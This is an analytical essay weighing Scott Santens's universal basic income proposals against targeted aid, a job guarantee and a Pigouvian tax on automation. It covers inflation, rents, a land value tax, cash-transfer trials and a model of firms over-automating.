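The main danger in replacing targeted aid is that poor people could end up worse off. CBPP's *Universal Basic Income May Sound Attractive* warns that taking money now aimed at the poorest fifth or two-fifths of the population and spreading it over everyone would increase poverty. In his HuffPost reply, Santens tried to answer this objection with the example of a single mother of two who gets $20,000 in housing, food and cash assistance, not counting Medicaid and child care. A UBI of $12,000 for her and $4,000 for each child would replace exactly that amount. He concluded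 that she would be far better off, because she could earn more without losing the payment. But she would have no more money than before until she found work, and then the taxes that fund the UBI would take part of her pay.

Widerquist and Rossbach would cut existing benefits only where no recipient would end up worse off, and would keep programs for medical care and education. This protects people with disabilities, who often need more than a flat payment, but it keeps much of the bureaucracy that Santens wants to remove.

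Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that no new system is needed. At any given time, most Americans are children, retired or otherwise without a job, and rich countries already know how to support such people through unemployment benefits, free education and guaranteed health care. Bruenig thinks more productive technology makes these programs easier to afford. This is a strong argument against the claim that AI makes a UBI the only answer, though US unemployment benefits would need to reach far more people than they do now.

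### Would higher prices cancel the payment?

In an early essay, *Wouldn't Unconditional Basic Income Just Cause Massive Inflation?*, Santens called the inflation objection the "New Zero Argument". The objection is that if everyone has an extra $1,000 a month, sellers and landlords will raise their prices until $1,000 buys nothing extra, and people with only the UBI will be as poor as people with nothing are today.

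This extreme form of the objection is very unlikely to be true. The adult in the table who earns $20,000 ends up with $26,000, so prices would have to rise by 30 percent to cancel the gain. Someone with no other income would be better off however much prices rose. But smaller price rises would reduce what the payment buys and hurt people who gain little or nothing from it.

How far prices rise depends mostly on where the money comes from. Santens's first answer was that a UBI would move existing money around instead of printing more. Moving money can still raise demand, because poorer people usually spend more of each extra dollar. If the people who gain from the Widerquist and Rossbach plan spent 30 cents more of each dollar than the people who pay for it would have, total spending would rise by about $235 billion, or less than 1 percent of GDP. If the government instead created the whole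 $4.86 trillion without raising taxes, it would add about 17 percent of GDP to people's incomes every year.

Santens now gives a more careful answer in *17 Key Variables That Determine UBI's Inflationary Impact*. He rates the inflation risk of $500 a month as very small and that of $1,300 as low to medium. He accepts that borrowing to pay for a UBI is riskier than taxing, and that prices rise more when firms are already producing all they can or face little competition. His list of variables is sensible, but he does not estimate how much each one matters, so the list can't be used to predict what his plan would do to prices.

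Some of his remedies could cause trouble too. A VAT holds down demand by leaving people with less money to spend, but shops would probably pass much of it on in a one-time price rise. He also suggests creating $200 billion a month for a UBI while cutting new bank lending by the same amount. The money supply would not grow, but businesses would struggle to borrow just when they needed to expand to serve new customers. And he wants the payment to rise with inflation, which protects recipients but would push prices up further if the UBI was causing the inflation.

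Widerquist and Rossbach are more cautious about new money than Santens's version of MMT might suggest. They think a large UBI needs new taxes to avoid rampant inflation, though spending cuts could replace some of those taxes. They mention economists who believe the United States usually has idle workers and factories, so the government could spend more without pushing up prices. But they don't count on this spare capacity to pay for a UBI, because many other programs would compete for it. Santens argues that AI will lower prices and so leave room to fund part of a UBI with new money. That may happen, but consumer prices are still rising.

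### Evidence from cash programs

The early essay relied on Alaska, which has paid its residents an annual dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and on Kuwait, which gave every citizen $4,000 in 2011. Santens noted that Alaska's inflation had been higher than the national rate before the dividend and lower afterwards, and that Kuwait's inflation fell after its payment. Both comparisons are weak evidence, because Alaska was coming out of an oil and pipeline boom and Kuwait paid only once. SocraticGadfly also pointed out that Alaska's dividend was only about $200 a month. *Price Effects of Universal Basic Income*, a study of the Alaskan dividend, notes that there is almost no research on how a UBI affects prices.

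The best experiments on whether cash payments raise prices come from poorer countries. In rural Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, a total equal to over 15 percent of the local economy. The economist Dennis Egger and colleagues compared villages and found that prices rose by only about 0.1 percent on average. In Mexico, the government gave some poor villages cash and others boxes of food. Jesse Cunha, Giacomo De Giorgi and Seema Jayachandran found that the cash had little effect on food prices on average, though prices moved more in isolated villages.

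These results are good evidence against the idea that cash automatically raises prices enough to cancel out its benefit. But the money came from outside the villages, so nobody there had to give up spending to fund it, and traders could bring in more goods from elsewhere. A national UBI would raise demand across the whole country at once. The experiments also provide little evidence about rent, the price that worries many Americans most.

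### Rents

Landlords in a crowded city can raise rents when tenants have more money, because builders cannot quickly add apartments. Phenomenal World describes the fear that, without rent regulation, housing costs would rise in proportion to incomes. Santens first answered that the country had five times as many vacant homes as homeless people, that a UBI would let people move to cheaper places, and that a company like Google might build and lease very cheap housing. But vacant homes are often far from jobs, and no national market in such housing has appeared. He later advised letting builders put up apartment blocks where the law now allows only single-family houses, which addresses the shortage itself.

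In 2026 Santens added a tax on land. In *The Land Dividend*, he compares a fifty-story tower with a parking lot next door on the same amount of land. The tower's owner pays much more tax today, because cities tax buildings. A land value tax would charge both owners the same, so the parking lot's owner would have a reason to build on it or sell it to someone who would. He claims this would push rents down.

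Economists have long liked this tax because it does not reduce the supply of land. A landlord who already charges as much as tenants will pay cannot easily charge more when the tax rises. Tax Policy Associates (2026), writing about Britain, also expect the burden to fall mainly on landlords. This is good reason to think the tax would not raise rents, but rents would fall only if owners built more homes, which zoning rules could still prevent. If a UBI did push up rents, land would become more valuable, and the government would collect part of the increase through the tax.

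Such a tax would be difficult to pass. SocraticGadfly objected in 2017 that Santens was counting on $1 trillion a year from a land tax that had never caught on nationally, and that valuing all the land in the country would be hard. The US Constitution is another obstacle because it requires Congress to divide a direct tax on land among the states by population. Landowners would therefore have to pay a higher rate in states where land is cheap than in states where it is expensive.

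## Would guaranteed jobs or a tax on automation work better?

Some of Santens's critics share his worry about insecure work and lost wages but prefer other remedies. Tcherneva favors a job guarantee, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each task that firms automate. Santens has replied to both proposals, and in 2026 he changed his mind about the tax.

### The case for guaranteed jobs

In an interview with Thomas Belaich and Ulysse Lojkine, *Guaranteeing the Right to Decent Work* (2021), Tcherneva argued that a basic income creates no jobs, so people who want work would still compete for too few openings. She also feared that governments would use it to replace existing safety nets. According to a Bureau of Labor Statistics review of her book, she draws on research showing that people who wanted work outnumbered the available jobs even when unemployment was low.

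A job guarantee would set a minimum standard for pay and conditions across the economy. In Tcherneva's example, if a McDonald's worker who faces harassment could leave for a decent public job, McDonald's would have to offer at least as much to keep its staff. The program would also grow in slumps, when private employers lay people off, and shrink in recoveries, when they hire again. Tcherneva argues that this would steady prices as well as spending. The Levy Economics Institute, where she is a research scholar, estimated that an American program would raise inflation by at most 0.74 percent, and that this effect would soon fall to 0.09 percent.

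She denies that the jobs would be make-work. Her main example is Argentina's Plan Jefes, which employed jobless people with dependent children between 2002 and 2007. Participants proposed many of the projects themselves, and she says they knew what local families needed. When the government later moved women from the jobs to cash payments, the women told her they would rather have kept the jobs.

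Tcherneva (2026) asks for much more in *After the Wreckage*. Every guaranteed job would come with Medicare, paid leave and free childcare, and she mentions a base wage of $20 an hour. She no longer thinks the program should be as small as possible, and now wants it to help staff clinics, nursing homes and childcare centers.

This makes the jobs more useful but weakens the case for the program as an economic stabilizer. The program can shrink in a boom only if its workers leave, and a nursing home still needs staff in a boom. Tcherneva accepts that nobody can draw a clear line between guaranteed jobs and ordinary public ones. The inflation estimate also predates the bigger program.

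### Should a basic income come first?

In his 2021 essay on Vocal, Santens replies to supporters of the job guarantee by retelling a story about Warren Mosler, a founder of MMT, who offered his children his business cards for doing chores. They had no interest until he required them to give him a number of cards each month or lose their video games. MMT economists tell the story to show how taxes give money its value. Santens notes that Mosler never threatened to stop feeding the children. He concludes that work is voluntary only when people's basic needs are met, and he calls a job guarantee without a UBI "monstrous".

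Tcherneva's program is voluntary too, and she would add it to the existing safety net. But Santens points out that American unemployment insurance reached only 28 percent of the unemployed before the pandemic. The others would have to choose between the government's job and no income. His argument is weaker in countries where nearly everyone who loses a job gets benefits.

He then imagines a person who can choose between $1,200 a month in unemployment income and a guaranteed job paying $2,500. He suggests giving everyone the $1,200 and paying $1,300 for the job instead. The person would have the same income as before, whether or not they took the job, but a parent at home and a low-paid private worker would also get the $1,200.

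The example has a drawback that Santens does not mention. If the guaranteed job pays $2,500 and people lose their benefits by taking any job, a private employer has to offer about $2,500 to compete. If everyone keeps the $1,200 UBI when they take a job, the employer has to offer only $1,300, or about $7.50 an hour for full-time work. Workers' minimum income stays the same, but the wage floor, which is a large part of what Tcherneva wants, is much lower. The government could avoid this by paying the full $2,500 on top of the UBI, but that would cost more.

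Santens also expects a job guarantee to produce useless jobs, because people with no other income will accept whatever work the government invents. With a UBI, they could refuse, and the useless jobs would go unfilled. Tcherneva answers that the programs tried so far were underfunded and ended too soon, and that make-work was not the problem. Both cite the anthropologist David Graeber, who collected accounts of jobs that the people doing them considered pointless. Many of those jobs were in private companies, so a job guarantee is not the only source of useless work.

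Santens's last objection is that job-creation policies get in the way of automation. If ten people with a giant machine can dig a tunnel in three months, he sees no sense in employing a hundred people for a year. This is a good argument against guaranteed jobs in construction but a weaker one against jobs in elder care, where human company is part of the service. Santens himself expects people to keep paying for human contact.

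### What happened in an Austrian town

A pilot program in Gramatneusiedl, Austria, offered a job to residents who had been out of work for at least nine months. Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner, who evaluated it, summarize the results in Economics for Inclusive Prosperity's *Welfare for the 21st century* (2026). Almost everyone accepted the offer. Long-term unemployment nearly disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not rise, as it might have if people had slowed their job search while waiting to qualify. Participants had more structured days, more social contact and a stronger sense of purpose. The net public cost was about €220 per participant per month, and participants' incomes rose by €153.

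A program in one town cannot show what a national one would do to wages or prices, and participants' sense of purpose doesn't measure the value of their work. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with Santens's claim that people would take such jobs only to escape poverty. Participation was voluntary, and the country had unemployment benefits but no UBI.

*What Do Unemployed Workers Want* (Lehner, 2026) reports a survey of unemployed Austrians. Each person heard about a guaranteed job and a guaranteed income that paid a randomly chosen €1,000, €1,500 or €2,000 a month. Most supported both policies. Jobs were more popular, and almost no one wanted the income but opposed the jobs. The comparison somewhat favored jobs, because the income would have replaced existing benefits and the jobs would not have.

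The survey also partly supports Santens. Far more people were willing to take a guaranteed job at €1,500 than at €1,000, which was about the average unemployment benefit. People who already have an income can hold out for a job that pays noticeably more, which is how he expects a UBI to work.

Kasy and Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people, since cash gives most recipients more control over their lives, but people who have been out of work for years may need the job itself. Tcherneva has moved a little in this direction, and now writes that neither a basic income nor a job guarantee alone can stop employers from relying on low pay and irregular hours, but that together they could form part of a wider set of reforms. She still considers the job guarantee the most important of those reforms, while Santens wants any job guarantee to be built on a basic income.

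### Why firms might automate too much

A job guarantee helps people after they have lost their jobs, whereas Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to change firms' decisions to replace workers. They model an industry of identical firms, each of which chooses what share of its tasks to automate. The table defines their symbols and gives the values for one of their examples, with the wage set to 1.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
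|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| w | Wage for one task | 1 |
| c | Cost of having AI do the task | 0.30 |
| s | Saving from automating the task, w − c | 0.70 |
| k | How quickly further tasks become harder to automate | 1 |
| λ | Share of their income that workers spend on the industry's products | 0.5 |
| η | Income replacement rate, the share of a displaced worker's lost pay that returns through new work, transfers or other sources | 0.30 |
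| ℓ | Sales the industry loses per automated task, λ(1 − η)w | 0.35 |

A worker who loses a wage of 1 gets 0.30 of it back and is 0.70 worse off. The worker would have spent half of that 0.70 on the industry's products, so the industry's sales fall by 0.35. The seven firms share the loss equally. The firm that automated the task saves 0.70 and loses only ℓ/N, or 0.05, in sales. Its six rivals together lose the other 0.30.

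Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and each further task costs more to hand over to AI. A firm stops when automating another task would no longer raise its profit, which happens at a share of (s − ℓ/N)/k, or 65 percent of tasks. If the firms could decide together, they would count the whole loss of 0.35 and stop at (s − ℓ)/k, or 35 percent. But a firm that held back alone would give up its own savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs.

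Both workers and owners are worse off at 65 percent automation than at 35 percent. At 35 percent, workers as a group keep about 76 percent of their original income, and each firm's profit rises by about 6 percent of its original wage bill. At 65 percent, workers keep about 55 percent, and profit rises by less than 2 percent of the original wage bill.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas model a UBI as a fixed amount of extra spending, since people receive it whether or not they have a job. The extra spending raises every firm's earnings, but automating one more task still saves a firm 0.70 and costs it 0.05 in sales, so it still stops automating at 65 percent. A tax on profits makes no difference either, because it takes the same fraction of the profit however much the firm automates.

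A Pigouvian tax, which equals the harm an activity does to others, does change the firm's decision. Here the tax on each automated task would be 0.30, the sales that rivals lose, or ℓ(1 − 1/N). The firm would then automate 0.70 − 0.30 − 0.05, or 35 percent, of its tasks.

The basic model leaves out what owners spend from their profits. In an extension that includes this spending, firms in the example would still automate 61 percent of their tasks if owners spent half their profits on the industry's products.

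A more serious problem is that the example treats 35 percent as best because it maximizes the firms' combined profits. A monopolist would choose that level without any tax. In the basic model, the industry produces the same amount however much it automates, so lost sales take the form of lower prices. People who still have their incomes benefit from those prices, but the calculation leaves out their gain. The workers' losses are real, but the example probably overstates how far society should hold automation back.

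Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also say that layoffs are not yet large or fast enough for the effect to be easy to detect. According to Dartmouth, the economist Nathan Zorzi supports the tax for a different reason, which is that displaced workers may run out of money while they retrain. He would use the tax to slow automation for about 40 years and then end it. A UBI would help these workers more, since it would give them something to live on while they retrained.

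### Would a basic income raise the replacement rate?

Santens replied in Forward Future, a newsletter, in mid-2026. He objected that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found that UBI has no effect on behavior only because they had defined it as something that cannot have one. They had cautioned that their result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs", but Santens thought this should have been their main point. He argued that people with a basic income could afford to retrain, start a business or hold out for a better job, all of which would raise η.

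If he is right, a UBI would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and the best level of automation, and it would do so without slowing automation, which would suit him. Suppose a UBI raised η from 0.30 to 0.50. Each layoff would then do less damage, so the best level in the example would rise from 35 to 45 percent, while firms would increase automation only slightly, to about 66 percent.

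But a UBI could also lower η if people used it to stop working, as Steve Forbes feared. In *My Response to Steve Forbes' Opposition to Universal Basic Income*, Santens reports Forbes's claims that UBI would corrode the work ethic and break the link between effort and reward. Santens replies that existing benefits discourage work more, because people lose them when they take a job. He adds that Forbes works despite having a large income from investments, but this proves little, since running a business magazine is more attractive than most jobs. Santens also counts study and childcare as work, which is reasonable, but they bring in no wages to tax.

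The evidence is mostly against Forbes. Economics for Inclusive Prosperity describes a German trial in which randomly chosen people received €1,200 a month for three years, with essentially no effect on whether they had jobs. Some recipients moved to part-time work, and the public lost about €90 a month per recipient in taxes and social insurance contributions, or 7.5 percent of the payment. In Finland, a trial with 2,000 unemployed people had modest effects on employment, and Santens says the recipients worked more hours. But trials like these don't include the taxes needed to fund a national UBI, and high tax rates could discourage work even if the payment did not.

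The German results do not support Santens on η. Recipients moved into and out of work at about the same rates as people without the payment. If many had found better-paid jobs, their tax payments should have gone up. But the trial covered the general population, so a UBI might still help people who had just been laid off.

Santens relies more on Alaska, where the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the annual dividend had no effect on overall employment. Part-time work increased, by 17 percent according to Santens. Because every resident gets the dividend, the study could detect jobs created by the extra spending, which a trial with scattered recipients would miss. It is good evidence that a small universal payment does not reduce overall employment. It does not show that people who lost good jobs found other good ones, and the increase in part-time work could even mean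 that they did not.

Santens could make a better argument that does not depend on anyone finding work. If an income tax pays for the UBI, people who lose their jobs stop paying that tax but keep the payment. Under the Widerquist and Rossbach plan, a single adult earning $32,000 breaks even, but after losing the job still has the $16,000 payment, which replaces half of the lost pay. For someone who earned $70,000, it replaces 23 percent. A UBI with this kind of tax would raise η and would therefore affect the firm's decision.

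But the government would have to replace the lost tax revenue, and if it taxed other workers to do so, they would spend less. Santens also now wants to raise much of the money from a VAT and new company shares, which would do less to cushion a lost wage. A job guarantee would cushion the loss more. A full-time job at $20 an hour pays $41,600 a year, or 59 percent of a lost $70,000 salary.

### Santens's two positions on the tax

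In his mid-2026 reply, Santens rejected a tax meant to slow automation, writing, "Automation isn't pollution". He was willing to tax the gains from automation to fund a dividend, and he suggested taxes on land and financial transactions as well as the new shares. By the logic of the model, these would raise money without changing how much firms automate, as he wanted.

By September, Santens had come to support the Pigouvian tax. Santens (2026), in *A 4-Day Workweek, Medicare for All...*, compares companies to 20 people overfishing a lake, where the fish represent consumers' spending. He now calls the lost spending an externality "just like pollution" and says the point of such a tax is to change behavior, with revenue as a side effect. A few months earlier, he had treated raising revenue as the whole point.

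Santens now accepts that firms should pay for the damage when they automate and keep the gains to themselves, but he still disagrees with Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas about UBI. He still does not oppose automation. Firms could avoid his tax by sharing what they gain, whether by giving workers a four-day week at full pay, cutting prices for customers, or paying displaced workers what he calls a Displacement Dividend.

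The payment to displaced workers fits the model best, since it raises η directly. The four-day week is harder to bring about, because a firm that automates a fifth of the work but still pays full wages saves nothing on labor. In the example, the firm would do better to pay the tax of 0.30 per task and keep the other 0.40 of its saving. The government would have to set the tax well above the harm to make the shorter week attractive, unless AI also helped the firm produce more.

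Others would spend the money from such a tax differently. Representative Greg Casar, in The American Prospect, proposes an AI tax that would pay for new jobs. Its rate would rise or fall to keep AI from increasing unemployment. He considers slower adoption of AI "a feature as much as a bug". Atolia, Holland and Kreamer, in *Optimal taxes and basic income during an episode of automation*, come closer to Santens's earlier position. In their model, workers who can vote on the matter choose to tax capital more heavily than labor and use the money for a partial UBI.

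Any tax on automation itself also requires officials to know what a firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest using payroll records, purchasing records and audits. These would work reasonably well for a company that replaces half its call center staff, but badly for a new company that uses AI from the start. Such a company has no one to lay off, even if it takes all its customers from firms that employ people.
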